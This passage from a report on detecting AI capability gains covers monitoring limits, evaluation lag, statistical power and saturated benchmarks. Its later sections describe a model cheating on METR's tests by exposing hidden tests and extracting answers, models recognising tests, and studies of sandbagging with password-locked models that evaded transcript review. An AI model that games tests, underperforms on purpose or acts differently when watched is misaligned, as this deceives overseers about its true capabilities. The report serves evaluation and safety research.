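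Ansari also rates each method against developers, companies that run models, users, and people who fine-tune models, at three levels of resources. Thirteen of the 20 methods are adequate against a user with few resources, six against a user with moderate resources, and three against a state-level user. When a state-level organisation runs the model itself, none is adequate and only three are partly effective. Such an organisation can use its own machines, where the provider's meters, filters and account limits do not apply.

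Reporting the results of capability tests is the method that comes closest to detecting a capability gain. Ansari rates it adequate for detecting that someone has fine-tuned a model, because the new results would differ from the old ones. But he marks this rating as doubtful, since a dishonest party could skip the test or run it on a different model.

When open-weight models run on private machines, Ansari says, there is no shared system to monitor. Developers and regulators then depend on what people choose to reveal, and a prize for better elicitation could give people a reason to reveal more. The best evidence that this might work is ARC Prize's public leaderboard, which made Land's 20-point gain known within weeks of GPT-5.2's release. But attackers have far more reason to hide a good method than puzzle solvers do. A prize for dangerous tasks would also have to take entries privately,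 because publishing the winning scaffold would make it available to everyone.

### Published tests of older models

Developers and regulators who follow the academic literature will often read about models that others have already overtaken. *Frontier Lag* (Gringras and Salahshoor, 2026) identified 18,574 papers published between January 2022 and April 2026 that tested language models in medicine, law, coding, education, science and other fields. It compared the best model in each paper with the best one available at the time of testing.

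The median paper was 10.45 points behind on the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks into one score, and the gap grew by about 4 points a year. For comparison, Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Claude Opus 4.5 are 7.9 points apart.

The size of the gap is uncertain because most papers do not give the date of testing. Gringras and Salahshoor assumed that testing took place 180 days before publication. Other assumptions, from no delay to a full year, gave median gaps between 3.8 and 14.8 points. In the 746 usable papers that gave a date, the median gap was 3.52 points. This figure does not depend on an assumption about timing, but researchers who report the date may be more careful about which model they use. Both figures show that published tests trail the best models, and the lower one suggests that the delay before publication accounts for much of the apparent gap.

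Few papers describe their scaffolds and settings, so the audit does not measure how far these fell short of the best ones. Only 18.4% of the full texts gave a test date. Among papers on models that can reason at length, 21.2% reported whether that feature was on. Only 1.18% (36 of 3,052) disclosed every setting that applied to their model. As a result, readers usually cannot tell whether a higher score in a later paper comes from the model, the tools or the reasoning setting.

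Gringras and Salahshoor propose a 13-item reporting checklist called VERSIO-AI. It is too new for anyone to know whether it works. An earlier audit of leading medical journals found that 50.9% of papers gave a test date, which may mean that journals can improve reporting, but better journals may also attract more careful researchers.

A checklist makes an old result easier to interpret, but updating the result requires testing the old model again. Epoch AI did something similar when it tried other models on the open mathematical problem that GPT-5.4 Pro had solved. Routine retesting could start with the older models that people still use most.

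### How many tasks it takes to see a gain

An evaluator comparing two versions of a system needs enough tasks to tell a real gain from luck. METR's 195 tasks, for example, were too few to rule out chance as the cause of GPT-4's rise from 30% to 38%.

Suppose she wants at most a 5% chance of reporting a difference when there is none, and an 80% chance of detecting an 8-point gain if it is real. Statisticians call the second figure the test's power. If each version gets its own set of independent tasks and one run at each, the number of tasks per version is

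*n* = (1.96 + 0.84)² × [*p*₁(1 − *p*₁) + *p*₂(1 − *p*₂)] / (*p*₂ − *p*₁)².

Here *p*₁ and *p*₂ are the two success rates, 1.96 comes from the 5% level and 0.84 from the 80% power. For 30% and 38%,

*n* = 7.84 × (0.21 + 0.2356) / 0.08² ≈ 546.

With 195 tasks per version, she would detect the gain only about 39% of the time. For an 80% chance of detection, the gain would have to be about 13.5 points.

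She can reduce the number by running both versions on the same tasks. Differences in difficulty then affect both scores equally, and only the tasks on which the results differ provide evidence of a change. Let *b* be the share of tasks that only the new version solves, and *c* the share that only the old version solves. The gain is *b* − *c*, and the number of tasks is approximately

*n* = 7.84 × [*b* + *c* − (*b* − *c*)²] / (*b* − *c*)².

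If the new version solves 12% of tasks that the old one fails, and fails 4% that the old one solves, she needs about 188 tasks. If the figures are 9% and 1%, she needs about 115. If success with one version is independent of success with the other, *b* is 26.6%, *c* is 18.6%, and she again needs 546 tasks.

METR ran both agents on the same tasks, so it needed fewer than 546 tasks. Its 195 tasks could have been just enough in the 12% and 4% case if they had been independent. But they came from only 12 families, so they provided less information than 195 independent tasks would have.

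Luck also affects the result on each task. If a model has an even chance of solving a task, two runs of the same version will give different results half the time. This raises *b* and *c* equally and hides real changes. Repeating each task several times and comparing the averages removes much of this noise.

Small, steady gains are the hardest to detect. Distinguishing a score of 30% from one of 32% takes about 8,400 separate tasks per version, so a monthly comparison with only the previous month's result will almost always miss a 2-point gain. After five months of such gains, the score has risen by 10 points, and about 353 tasks per version are enough to detect the change. An evaluator should therefore compare each new result with the original one as well as with the latest.

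Evaluators need to keep a record of every run, because a total score from January cannot be compared task by task with a result from June. Full records also let an evaluator correct mistakes later, as Starace did when he excluded the GAIA runs that a software defect had ended.

### Tests with no room left

A model that solves 96 of the 100 tasks in a test can gain at most four points, however much it improves. When most models score this high, the test is saturated, and a flat score is weak evidence of whether their abilities are still growing.

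Benchmark saturation makes it hard to tell whether scaffolds still matter. The UK AI Security Institute's *Frontier AI Trends Report* (2025) compares SWE-bench results over time for the strongest model of the time in a simple ReAct scaffold and for the best agent built outside the institute. The gap was largest in late 2024, when the better scaffolds raised average success by almost 40%, and has since narrowed. The institute cannot say whether scaffolds have become less important, the benchmark has run out of hard tasks, or scaffold builders have yet to catch up with the newest models.

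The comparison still shows why a fixed reference scaffold is useful. If the best outside score rises while the reference score stays the same, the gain came from the set-up, and if both rise, the model probably improved. But the reference score alone would not have shown any of the outside scaffolds' advantage, and the institute acknowledges that its own tests may underestimate models' maximum capabilities.

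Harder tasks are the right fix for a saturated benchmark, but they take time to build. In the meantime, plotting scores against token budget can reveal some gains that don't show up in the top score, because a better system may reach the same score with fewer tokens.

### When the score depends on how evaluators treat cheating

Harder tasks do not help if a model cheats on them. When METR tried to measure GPT-5.6 Sol's time horizon at 50% success, the model cheated more often than any other public model METR had tested in its ReAct scaffold. METR defines cheating as exploiting bugs in the test environment or using methods the task forbids. In some runs, the model's intermediate submissions included code that exposed information about the hidden tests. In another task, the model extracted hidden source code that revealed the expected answer.

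METR calculated the time horizon in three ways.

| Treatment of runs with cheating | Estimated time horizon | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Count them as failures, METR's usual rule | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Leave them out | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| Count them as successes | Over 270 hours | Not given |

Transformer's *GPT-5.6 cheats so much its testers couldn't measure it* notes that the lowest figure puts the model roughly level with Claude Opus 4.6 and below Claude Mythos. The highest figure, nearly seven working weeks, is far outside the range METR's tasks can measure reliably.

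Counting a run as a failure or a success requires a doubtful assumption about whether the model could have solved the task honestly. Leaving the runs out discards all the data on several of the long tasks that matter most for the estimate. METR considers none of the three figures a robust measurement. It instead used the long-term trend and other benchmark scores supplied by OpenAI to conclude that the model was probably not far ahead of its rivals.

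The same problem can distort comparisons between two versions of a model. METR believes that the wording of prompts and instructions affects how often models cheat. If a developer rewrites a prompt and the model cheats less, METR's usual rule could give it a longer time horizon even though its abilities have not changed. The rule could also hide a real improvement that comes with more cheating.

Publishing all three results, as METR did, is the best immediate remedy because it lets readers see how much depends on the scoring. Evaluators can do the same for older models if they have stored the runs. They should also fix the tasks and run them again, because if a model never made an honest attempt, rescoring can't show how well it would have done.

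### Models that recognise a test

A model that can tell a test from ordinary use might behave differently in each. *EvalDetectBench* (Li, Ochwang'i and colleagues, 2026) measured how well 12 models can do this. Each model read 413 records of tests and 333 of real use, including conversations and coding sessions, and answered questions such as whether the exchange came from a benchmark or a working product.

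The results use a measure called AUROC, which is the chance that a model rates a random record of a test as more test-like than a random record of real use. A score of 0.5 is no better than guessing, and 1 is perfect. The models scored between 0.76 and 0.89. The newest model did best in each of the three closed model families, from Anthropic, OpenAI and Google, and Claude Opus 4.6 had the highest score overall.

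A model that recognises a test when asked may not think about it unprompted, and may not change its behaviour even if it does. Li and colleagues chose the questions that worked best for each model, so they treat their scores as an upper limit on what models notice unprompted. That limit holds only if the models answered honestly, which nobody has tested. The sample of real use is also imperfect because it comes from public sources. Ideally, the ratings would not depend on which model wrote a record, but this explained 11% of their variation.

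Models sometimes say they suspect they are being tested. Li and colleagues cite Anthropic's finding that the rate at which Claude Sonnet 4.5 did so rose from 20% to 80% during training. *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models* (2026) describes an outside evaluator who declined to assess whether a leading model was misaligned, because the model mentioned being tested so often that the results seemed unreliable.

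A model's awareness that it is being tested is a more obvious problem for tests of behaviour than for tests of ability, since a model can behave well just for the test but cannot fake solving a problem it finds too hard. This awareness can still distort a capability score, because the model may look for weaknesses in the grading or deliberately do badly.

Li and colleagues recommend reporting how recognisable a test is alongside its results, but one number may not be enough. *Evaluation Awareness Is Not One Capability* (2026), a study of 37 open models, argues that different benchmarks measure only partly related forms of awareness, and that safety claims can mislead if they do not specify which form they mean. Researchers with access to a model's internals can also suppress the signals associated with awareness and see whether the model's behaviour changes. Li and colleagues cite several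 experiments in which it did, but outsiders cannot run such experiments on closed models.

### Models that underperform on purpose

Deliberate underperformance, or sandbagging, could hide a gain completely. The UK AI Security Institute reported in December 2025 that models could sometimes sandbag when told to, but that there was no evidence yet of models trying it spontaneously. Other researchers have seen sandbagging in scenarios they designed to encourage it. Sandbagging therefore seems less likely to explain a low score today than a poor scaffold or a small token budget.

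Sandbagging is also hard to prove, because an evaluator has to know what the model could have done. *Propensities Please* (2026) addresses this by using only questions that the model has already answered correctly under normal conditions. The researchers tell the model that a high score on a dangerous-capability test would lead to its modification, then present a harmless test made up of these questions as a proxy for such a test. A drop in the model's score suggests that it is holding back. The method shows whether a model is inclined to sandbag, but not whether it did so in any earlier evaluation.

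Another approach comes from psychologists who check whether patients are faking memory problems. On a test with four options per question, someone who knows nothing will get about 25 of 100 right. A score of 17 or lower happens by luck only about 4% of the time, so it suggests that the person knows the answers and is avoiding them. *Below-Chance Blindness* (2026) tried this on small language models told to underperform. The models favoured certain answer positions rather than avoiding the right answers, so the check does not reliably catch them. It would also miss a model that deliberately matches a weaker model's score.

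*Auditing Games for Sandbagging* (Taylor, Black and colleagues, 2025) describes the most realistic test of detection so far, a game run at the UK institute with FAR.AI and Anthropic. One team prepared five models. Two were password-locked, like the models Greenblatt and colleagues built, and three were harmless but had odd habits, such as overusing double negatives. To count as a sandbagger, a model had to score at least 10 points higher with the password on 100 questions, and the difference had to be statistically significant in a paired test. A 10-point gain is significant if 15 wrong answers become right with the password and 5 right answers become wrong, but not if the numbers are 20 and 10.

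A second team had to identify the sandbaggers. In 160 person-hours of reading transcripts, trying prompts and examining the models' internal activity, it classified only one of the five models correctly. It missed one sandbagger and wrongly flagged all three harmless models. With another 80 hours and permission to train the models, it found the sandbagger it had missed but still got only two of the five right.

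Reading transcripts failed to expose the sandbagging models, largely because they had learned to imitate a real, weaker model. Probes, which look for signs of deception in a model's internal activity, did better but raised false alarms. *Eliciting sandbagged LLM capability via structural interventions on attention-head functional networks* (2026) reports that probes work differently from model to model and transfer poorly between kinds of deception.

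Training was much better at recovering hidden abilities than at detecting that a model had hidden them. Training on one correct worked example from the test restored every sandbagger's full performance. The same training sometimes improved the harmless models too, so a higher score did not prove that a model had been holding back. This matters less for a safety decision, which depends on how well the model can perform, whatever the reason for its earlier score. Taylor and colleagues recommend this kind of training as a short-term precaution.

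The recommendation is based on narrow evidence. Training helped only when it used the same kind of task that the model was failing on purpose. Both sandbaggers in the main game came from one base model, Llama 3.3 70B, and the tests had clear right answers. Like other password-locked models, the sandbaggers may also have been unusually easy to unlock.

METR found GPT-5.6 Sol's cheating partly reassuring, because it was obvious and OpenAI had reported similar incidents. If a later model misbehaves much less, it may have become more trustworthy, or it may have learned to avoid detection. METR says a traditional pre-release test cannot tell which, because that requires deep access to the developer's internal systems.
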